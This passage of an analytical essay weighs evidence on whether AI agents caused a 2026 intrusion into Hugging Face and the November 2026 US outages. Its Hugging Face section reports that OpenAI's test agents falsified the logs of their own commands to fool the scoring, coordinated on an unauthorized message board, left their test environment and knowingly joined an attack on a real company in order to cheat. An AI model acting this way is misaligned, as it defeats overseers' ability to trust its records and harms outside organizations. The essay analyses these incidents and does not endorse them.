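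It is less clear whether the outage involved AI indirectly, because the oversized file listed the inputs to a machine-learning model. But the model didn't make a bad decision or prompt the permission change. Ordinary software crashed while loading the file, and if that counts as AI involvement, so will a great many outages at internet companies.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face also started with a combination of weak signals. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026), the company uses language models to sort through security alerts, and it found the intrusion through a correlation between several alerts. The attacker had reached some internal datasets and several credentials (passwords or digital keys). Hugging Face used the alerts to decide where to look, then based its conclusions on detailed logs.

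The logs contained several signs of an autonomous agent. The attacker had carried out many thousands of actions from a large number of temporary computing environments, and its control system moved itself between public services. The attacker also appeared to use a software framework for AI agents that do security research.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. That averages 2.7 actions a minute, day and night, for four and a half days. No single person works like that, but an ordinary script could, so the pace alone doesn't show that AI was involved. The signs of an agent framework were better evidence of AI involvement.

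None of this identified the agent's owner. Hugging Face thought the attacker might have used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an openly available model that had none. It reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI didn't know either. According to its technical report, it contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. If someone had asked OpenAI that day whether its own agents were involved, it could honestly have said it had no sign of this, but that would have been weak evidence because it hadn't yet found the relevant records.

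On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own research systems. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored in an account on another company's service, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realized that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

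Hugging Face had found the same outside account in its investigation, along with the network name of OpenAI's internal software store. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the intrusion during a test of their hacking abilities.

### Matching records and timing

The table gives the rough probability of each piece of evidence if OpenAI's agents were responsible and if someone else was. These probabilities are judgments, not measured frequencies.

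| Evidence | If OpenAI's agents did it | If someone else did it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had released a model in the past week | Fairly likely | Almost as likely |
| The attacker carried out thousands of automated actions | Very likely | Likely for any agent or script |
| OpenAI's agents held credentials that the attacker had taken | Very likely | Unlikely |
| Both investigations found the same outside account | Likely | Very unlikely |
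| Hugging Face's evidence included the name of OpenAI's internal software store | Likely | Very unlikely |
| The agents' own logs lined up with Hugging Face's logs | Very likely | Practically impossible |

OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 on July 9, two days before the company's agents first got into Hugging Face's systems. An observer could have used that date to blame the right company, but for the wrong reason. A version of GPT-5.6 without the public product's safeguards did take part, but the main culprit was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A recent release preceded both this intrusion and the Cloudflare outage, so an investigator couldn't have used release timing to tell which one AI had caused.

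The credentials are weaker evidence than they may seem, because OpenAI's agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too. OpenAI's report says only that the match made it possible that both companies were looking at the same incident. The outside account and the name of the software store made the connection much stronger.

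These matches are not independent, since an outsider who found the agents' stored files might have learned both the credentials and the name of the software store from them. But this dependence matters much less than it does for timing signals, because the strongest match alone would be very improbable if an outsider were responsible. Anyone who blames an outsider would also have to explain why the agents' logs contain the attack, action by action.

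A large ratio also makes the choice of prior matter less. If the matching records together have a ratio of 10,000, a prior of 1% becomes 99.0% and a prior of 20% becomes 99.96%. With the payment case's joint ratio of 4.3, the same priors become 4% and 52%.

Hugging Face's logs also helped because they provided a check independent of the agents' transcripts, which were not fully reliable. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that some agents had learned to falsify the record of their own commands. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained such changes, all of them small. The agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scoring, not investigators, but false entries mislead investigators too.

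Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations. Their investigation is less independent as evidence of who was responsible, because it relied on OpenAI's records rather than a separate observation of the attack. They spent six days at OpenAI, which supplied the transcripts and could remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI didn't pay them, and they say they noted any important redactions. Confirming OpenAI's own account was outside the scope of their work.

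Matching records can establish who carried out an attack but leave the motive uncertain. Hugging Face and OpenAI had said that the agents wanted to steal the test answers. Wijk and colleagues corrected OpenAI's interpretation of the records, concluding that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it, because many already had good reason to think their tasks were impossible.

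### AI initiative or human error

People also disagreed about whether the agents had acted on their own initiative or OpenAI had set up the test badly.

There is plenty of evidence for human error. OpenAI reduced the models' safeguards and told them to find and exploit security flaws. It trained the main model to be highly persistent, and it accidentally gave many agents tasks they couldn't complete. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged agents probing the research network, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. After agents crashed the internal software store in early July, OpenAI made some repairs and resumed testing on July 7.

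A user quoted by Platformer argued that the only intent in such a system comes from the prompt that starts it. Schneier, a security expert, asked why OpenAI wasn't facing charges under US computer-crime law and compared the incident to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that spread out of control.

However, OpenAI didn't tell its agents to contact each other, leave the test environment or attack a real company. In its August account, OpenAI called their actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside the scope of their tasks, but they took part to help the group find a way to cheat. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. An impossible task can explain why an agent looked for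 a way to cheat, but it doesn't explain this degree of cooperation.

The numbers can support either side. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in, so the behavior was not limited to a few unusual agents. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used the board, and we can't tell how many of those would have joined if they had found it.

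Platformer argues that AI companies are responsible for their models and also don't fully control them. This seems right, because the attack happened only because poor isolation let the agents reach Hugging Face and the agents kept going after their task turned out to be impossible. The agents directly caused the attack, whoever deserves the blame.

Willison (2026), in *The first known runaway AI agent*, linked to a commentary by Martin Alderson that raised the more cynical possibility that the attack was a marketing stunt. The matching records are not evidence against this, because they would match equally well if OpenAI had staged the attack. A stunt is less likely because Hugging Face went to the police and OpenAI had to admit it had missed several warnings.

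### Why two cases can't give an error rate

The first suspicion was wrong in one case and right in the other. Even if the two cases were a random sample, one error in two would be compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. It is also unclear how to count the errors, because Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack at first but had the right answer by 13:37.

The sample is also far from random, because both companies published unusually detailed accounts. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about how organizations learn from failures, says companies generally prefer to say less because details invite criticism (quoted in Elezea's *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage*, 2025). Some failures never get a public explanation, and Cloudflare's review of internet disruptions in the third quarter of 2025 includes several whose causes were unexplained.

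The attribution also depended partly on luck, because the alert that led OpenAI to the Hugging Face credentials came from separate activity on its own systems, which had contributed nothing to the intrusion. Without that alert, the attacker might still be an unidentified agent. If a criminal had run an open model on private computers, there might have been no company to compare records with. Confirmed cases therefore probably overrepresent agents whose developers keep good logs and are willing to share them.

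A better way to measure error rates would be to record predictions before anyone knows the answer. Hochstein (2026), in *Verizon outage report predictions*, did this for a January 2026 telephone outage, predicting that planned maintenance would turn out to be a contributing factor. If investigators did the same after every large failure, and gave a probability that an AI agent had caused it, they could later check whether agents had caused about 18% of the failures they rated at 18%.

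About 30 failures with all three timing signals and a known cause would be enough to tell an 18% rate from a 44% rate fairly reliably. In the payment case, all three signals precede only about one failure in ten, so investigators would need to find the causes of nearly 300 failures.

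## The US outages of November 2026

Over six days in November 2026, technical failures hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the bank JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, the National Security Agency (NSA) and Apple. Investigators have only partly explained these outages, so the evidence for judging this case is incomplete. The table gives the official explanations as of December 5.

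| Date | Failure | Official explanation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 12–13 | Microsoft's email and office services fail worldwide for almost 24 hours | A hidden software defect, exposed by heavy load on a shared gateway | Final report, November 20 |
| November 13 | The FAA stops departures nationwide for more than four hours | A flood of messages after router work | Preliminary |
| November 16 | Chase's payments and online banking slow down for hours | A software bug | Short statement |
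| By November 17 | A United system fails and delays flights | None | None |
| November 17 | The NSA's classified internal network goes down | Routine maintenance | Short statement |
| November 17 | Apple's App Store, Apple Music and other services fail | A faulty internal update | Status notice |

Microsoft's explanation is the most complete. Its final report replaced a preliminary one from November 15, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the failure to a software defect in its gateway servers, which sit between users and services such as email. The defect made the servers stop responding under heavy load. On November 12, planned maintenance had reduced their capacity, traffic from the Teams chat program had moved onto them, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft says the servers could normally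 have handled these conditions together. When some servers stopped responding, the system sent their users to the remaining ones, which then failed too. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers were down, Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna said in Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage*.

The FAA's contractor, L3Harris, was installing a router at a radio site in Arkansas when the flight stop began. The head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, told Congress on December 1 that the technician had forced the change through without knowing that the fiber line was faulty. This set off a "firestorm" of signals on a backup line, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). According to Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026), L3Harris blames two incompatible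 types of router, while the router's maker says the device worked as the installer had configured it. Someone familiar with the inquiry told The Washington Post that investigators had not reached a final determination, according to EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026).

Much less is public about the other four failures. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* reports that an FBI official traced Chase's outage to software the bank had released earlier that day.

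### The case for AI on November 17

At the time, it was reasonable to wonder whether AI had caused the outages. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, three days before the Microsoft outage and four days before the flight stop, and its test results were still news. Microsoft and the FAA had mentioned unusual traffic. Throughout the autumn, developers had disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' systems. Many people were suspicious, though not always of AI. A stranded traveler quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Is everything just broken?* thought of a cyberattack, and the novelist Stephen King joked that aliens had landed.

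The traffic came from ordinary sources. About 15 hours before the outage, a network routing problem in the eastern United States made Teams requests time out, so an automatic system moved Teams to a backup gateway it shared with Microsoft's email service, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. Three hours into the outage, Microsoft concluded that the problem was the number of unavailable servers, not a traffic spike, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

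International Business Times UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports that the FAA's old equipment became unstable after receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. That is at least 200 a second, which network devices can easily reach if they keep retrying. The network stabilized once L3Harris blocked two sites, including the one with the new router. As with Cloudflare's restored file, this recovery is much better evidence of the cause than any date.

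Both problems also began before Claude Fable 5.2 came out. Microsoft introduced its defect in July. L3Harris made its first, failed attempt to install the Arkansas equipment on October 21, which was 19 days before the release.

### What the timing signals were worth

The release (R) and the reported jump in capability (C) were both present for the Microsoft outage and the flight stop, but the public evidence didn't show agent-like traffic (T). Microsoft and the FAA had reported unusual traffic, which is a much weaker signal because overloaded networks nearly always have some. If half of all large network failures involve a traffic surge, the likelihood ratio for a surge can't exceed 2, whatever its source.

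The signals then need grouping:

- R and C both came from the release of Claude Fable 5.2. With the payment case's numbers, their joint ratio is about 2.1.
- Someone who suspects one AI cause behind both the Microsoft outage and the flight stop can count the release only once. The two failures were a day apart, so a release in the week before one was almost certain to be in the week before the other.
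- Complaints about other banks belong with Chase. Those banks were slow only in transactions with Chase, as its spokesperson explained in Business Standard's *What we know about the online banking disruption affecting US customers*.
- Anthropic and OpenAI also had trouble that week because they use Microsoft's services, according to International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). A disruption at an AI company might look suspicious, but this one was an effect of the Microsoft outage.

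Suppose the prior for direct AI causation was between 1% and 5% for each failure. We can give R and C together a ratio between 1 and 2.1, and the unusual traffic a ratio between 1 and 2. The probability that an agent caused the Microsoft outage was then between 1% and 18%, and the same range applies to the flight stop. For the other four failures, which had no reported surge, the range is 1% to 10%. (This generously counts the release as recent for all of them.)

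All of these inputs are guesses. The prior matters most, because with a 1% prior even the highest ratios give a probability of only 4%. An observer on November 17 therefore had reason to ask whether AI was responsible, but not to conclude that it was.

### Mullin's unnamed contact

The most prominent person to blame AI was the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin. "I believe that it's the SI," he told Fox News on November 16, using the administration's term for AI, "super intelligence". *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the claim came from one contact in the technology industry, whom Mullin wouldn't name. The contact theorized that programs that write and repair their own code could overwhelm systems that can't keep up.

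Nothing in the interview suggests that the contact had seen a log from any of the failed systems. If someone in that position would suggest AI as the cause 60% of the time when it was responsible and 40% of the time when it wasn't, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Mullin only repeated the theory, so a cabinet secretary's backing doesn't raise that ratio.

The theory was also vague about whether an AI system had broken something directly or people were installing AI-written code too fast. The next day Mullin spoke of new technology on top of very old computer systems, which is closer to indirect involvement. In the Fox interview, Mullin had also called the incidents unrelated and been 98% certain that there was no cyberattack. Fortune still claimed in the headline of Lichtenberg's article that the White House was starting to admit that bank accounts and airline tickets were "under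 attack from rogue AI".

### One article about patches

Two days after Mullin's interview, several outlets reported that rushed patches for flaws found by AI had caused the outages. They were all repeating one article by Jeff Stein in The Washington Sun, which cited three people familiar with private talks. In those talks, bank executives and the NSA had reportedly given members of Congress this explanation.

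The copies differed in how clearly they identified the original source. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, named the newspaper and warned that The Next Web had not verified the story. Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026) quoted the article directly. In Russian, The Insider's *Конгресс США уведомили, что массовые сбои компьютерных систем вызваны попытками устранить уязвимости* credited the newspaper, but *Банковские руководители и АНБ представили в Конгрессе объяснение массовых сбоев* (2026) attributed the story only to three sources. A reader could easily mistake the two Russian articles for separate reports.

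Tangermann (2026) covered the same story under a much stronger headline, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*. In the text, Tangermann explains that people had overloaded their systems while installing updates, which is indirect AI involvement.

Even the three original sources are less independent than they sound. They could confirm what the executives and the NSA had told Congress, but not necessarily whether it was true. The banks and the NSA know about their own systems but wouldn't have first-hand knowledge of Microsoft's gateway or the FAA's routers, and the later accounts of those two failures don't mention a rushed security patch. The article may therefore be right about the outages at the banks and the NSA but wrong about the two largest.

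The best evidence for the patch explanation comes from a named official who identified the software. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on the record that the NSA outage followed a patch for flaws in PHP, a programming language used for websites. Business Standard's *What is NSANet, the classified US intelligence network hit by an outage?* reports that some systems had not come back up after the patch. But Clayton presumably got his information from the NSA, which was also one of the parties that briefed Congress, so his statement may not be independent of what Congress was told. He also didn't say who had found the flaws. Calling this outage an example of indirect AI involvement requires assuming that AI found them, or that fear of AI-equipped attackers hurried the patch.

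Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, gave a similar explanation in Republic World's *NSA Internal Network Goes Offline Amid Week Of US System Outages* and added that "we still need to get to the bottom of these incidents". Warner may have heard the explanation from the same officials, so his statement adds little evidence.

The Wall Street Journal's reporting was more independent because it drew on separate accounts from several organizations. According to Stanciuc, its reporter Robert McMillan found that most of the organizations blamed system upgrades that had gone wrong. This supports only the claim that upgrades caused outages. People upgrade systems for many reasons; the FAA's contractor, for example, was replacing copper wire with fiber.

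Chris Krebs, the former cybersecurity official, told WGCU that there was no available evidence of a common patch, but he still thought that AI-assisted searches for flaws, and the patching that followed, were probably a common factor. This informed judgment about how such outages happen can reasonably raise the prior for indirect AI involvement, but it isn't a new observation of these failures. Krebs also argued against a criminal attack, because ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, would have stopped United for about a day and displayed a demand for money. United's outage lasted an hour and a half. This argument doesn't rule out an AI agent that broke something by accident, since it would have no reason to demand money.

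Retelling can also change a claim. Tucker and Toropin (2026), in *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*, quoted Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying there was "zero evidence" that the incidents had anything to do with hackers or other hostile actors. TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* instead applied "zero evidence" to any connection between the outages. Rubio also said the outages had distinct causes, but a shared rush to install patches would connect them without a hostile actor.

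### The worst run in 13 years

People also disagreed about whether the week was unusual. TechRadar reported that AI researcher Rohit Krishnan found it was probably the worst sequence of technology outages since August 2013. Mark Giles of Ookla, which owns Downdetector, said that major disruptions have generally become rarer since 2022, excluding the pandemic years. UA.News' *In the US, Downdetector recorded 6.4 million outage reports in a week* attributes Giles's remarks to Fortune.

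These findings can both be true, because Krishnan was judging a run of outages, while Giles was counting large failures one at a time. Giles defines a major disruption as more than 50,000 US complaints about one company in a day. TechRadar doesn't explain how Krishnan defined an outage or compared one run with another. The result of that comparison could depend on whether Krishnan counted organizations, hours or people affected.

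A bad week can happen even while the overall rate of disruptions is falling. Suppose that major disruptions had dropped from 20 a year to 10, and that they happen independently. Weeks with three or more would then occur about once every 3 years at the old rate and once every 19 years at the new one. The worst week in 13 years could therefore be a coincidence even at the lower rate, and Giles thought it probably was.

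Giles's measure also misses some of the failures that worried people. The NSA's network, for example, could never meet the threshold, because the public doesn't use that network. Microsoft clearly met the threshold with 3.9 million US complaints, and apparently so did Apple with about 81,000 and Chase with about 90,000. Lichtenberg gives a figure of nearly 5,000 for Chase, probably because that was the peak at one moment rather than the total.

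Downdetector received 6.4 million US complaints in the week ending November 17, four times the usual number. Most of them, 3.9 million, were about Microsoft. The remaining 2.5 million were about 1.6 times the usual number. Kehoe, also of Ookla, told Mashable that more services had problems that week than in all but a few weeks of the past year.

The cluster is still some evidence for the patch explanation. Suppose the normal rate is 10 major disruptions a year and rushed patches had doubled it. Three or more in a given week would be about seven times as likely as at the normal rate. A 20% prior probability that patches had doubled the rate would therefore rise to 64%. If patches did double the rate, they caused half of all disruptions, so the chance that any given one was due to a patch rises from 10% to 32%.

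The 20% and the assumption that patches would double the rate are both guesses. The same calculation works for any other cause that doubles the rate, including rogue agents, so the cluster can't show whether AI was involved directly or indirectly. Comparing the rates of major disruptions before and after patching surged in the summer of 2026 would be a better test than the trend since 2022. Even then, Giles pointed out, Downdetector collects complaints and can't determine their cause.

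### How much a denial should count

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of AI companies, didn't trust the official explanations. "I doubt we are getting full candor for these incidents," he told Lichtenberg. He also doubted that anyone had fully investigated them.

That was a fair objection on November 17, when Microsoft had published only a preliminary report and the FAA was still looking for the root cause. Microsoft had first blamed an earlier "network capacity upgrade" and later a software defect from July. Lamanna had said that 14% of the gateway's capacity was missing because of an unrelated issue the day before, but the final report attributed this to planned maintenance. The NSA publicly described "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance", but by that night it had closed its headquarters to most employees, according to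 CNN reporting cited in Attack of the Fanboy's *NSA internal network used to share classified information faces an outage*. OpenAI's late disclosures were another reason for doubt.

However, a company might also lack candor about a careless employee, an untested update or a neglected server. Marcus shared the intuition of Mullin's contact but offered no observation that pointed to an agent. Marcus did suggest that outside researchers look for such evidence in public logs.

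We can estimate how much evidence a denial provides by asking how likely the denial would be if an agent were responsible. The percentages below are guesses.

| Statement | Chance if an agent was responsible | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio for direct causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A denial within a day or two | 90% | 98% | 0.92 |
| A later denial without details | 50% | 98% | 0.51 |
| A detailed account of another cause, partly open to outside checks | 4% | 80% | 0.05 |

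An early denial is almost no evidence that AI wasn't involved, even from an honest organization, because the organization may not know the cause yet. Bedford said on November 14 that there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", before investigators had identified the faulty equipment. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to deny that AI was involved, because it sells AI products.

Microsoft's final report is much stronger evidence than the company's denials. A false account would have to fit what customers and many engineers had seen, and Microsoft would be unlikely to invent one that embarrassed it. The company admitted that its tests had missed the defect, partly because they used older hardware, and Lamanna said that the safeguards meant to contain a failure hadn't worked. Internal memos seen by Reuters describe a confused response, and one repeats Lamanna's remark that the component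 had already had about ten years of "acceptable failures". Employees wrote those memos for colleagues, so they had less reason to protect the company's public image.

The best evidence against an AI agent having caused the flight stop is the dispute among the parties. L3Harris, the FAA and the device's maker all have reasons to blame someone else. The maker, owned by Hewlett Packard Enterprise, disputes that its device was a router, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*. A rogue AI agent would have been a convenient excuse for L3Harris and the maker, yet both have argued about equipment and installation instead. Their not blaming an agent is weaker evidence if neither had the records to recognize one. The FAA's emphasis on outdated equipment calls for some caution because the administration is asking Congress for $50 billion to modernize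 the system, but that interest gives it no obvious reason to hide an agent.

Earlier FAA failures also make an ordinary cause easier to believe. People feared a cyberattack when a 2023 failure grounded flights, but the FAA found that contract workers had deleted critical files. Government investigators found that a technician from Harris, a predecessor of L3Harris, had caused a 2009 outage by misconfiguring a router.

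The denials also differ in what they rule out. Microsoft ruled out AI agents and AI tooling. Chase said there was no evidence its trouble was "cyber-related" (Asianet Newsable, *Why Are US Banks Reporting Outages?*, 2026), which doesn't clearly cover an agent's mistake on the bank's own systems. An outage attributed to "a software bug" could also have come from a rushed patch for a flaw that an AI found.

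### Direct causation, rushed patches or separate faults

The next table combines the timing signals with the official explanations. The third column is a guess at how much each explanation should reduce the odds of direct causation. The figures for indirect involvement are judgments based on what each organization said it was doing when its system failed. "Separate fault" means AI had no role, and its probability is whatever remains.

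| Failure | Direct causation from timing alone | Explanation divides the odds by | Direct AI causation | Indirect AI involvement | Separate fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1–18% | 20–100 | 0.01–1% | 5–30% | 69–95% |
| FAA | 1–18% | 10–50 | 0.02–2% | 1–5% | 93–99% |
| Chase | 1–10% | 2–5 | 0.2–5% | 10–50% | 45–90% |
| United | 1–10% | 1 | 1–10% | 10–50% | 40–89% |
| NSA | 1–10% | 3–10 | 0.1–4% | 40–90% | 6–60% |
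| Apple | 1–10% | 2–5 | 0.2–5% | 10–50% | 45–90% |

Only the NSA outage could easily have indirect involvement as its leading explanation. Its range is wide because it is not known who found the PHP flaws or why the patch was urgent. Indirect involvement is unlikely in the FAA outage because the contractor was modernizing a telephone network, and no public account connects that work to an AI-found flaw.

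Microsoft's outage is harder to classify. Lamanna said the July defect came from a "fix" for the gateway servers but didn't say what the fix was for. If it repaired a security flaw that AI had found, AI was indirectly involved. Even then, the outage would be a weak example of an overnight patch breaking a system, because the change had run for more than three months without trouble.

"AI caused the outages" is also a much stronger claim than "an AI agent caused at least one of them". If we treat the six failures as independent, the chance of at least one direct case is about 1.5% with the lowest figures in the table and 25% with the highest. Most of the 25% comes from Chase, United and Apple, which have the least detailed explanations, so it reflects missing information more than evidence of an agent. Chase could remove some of the uncertainty by explaining what its November 16 release was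 supposed to change.
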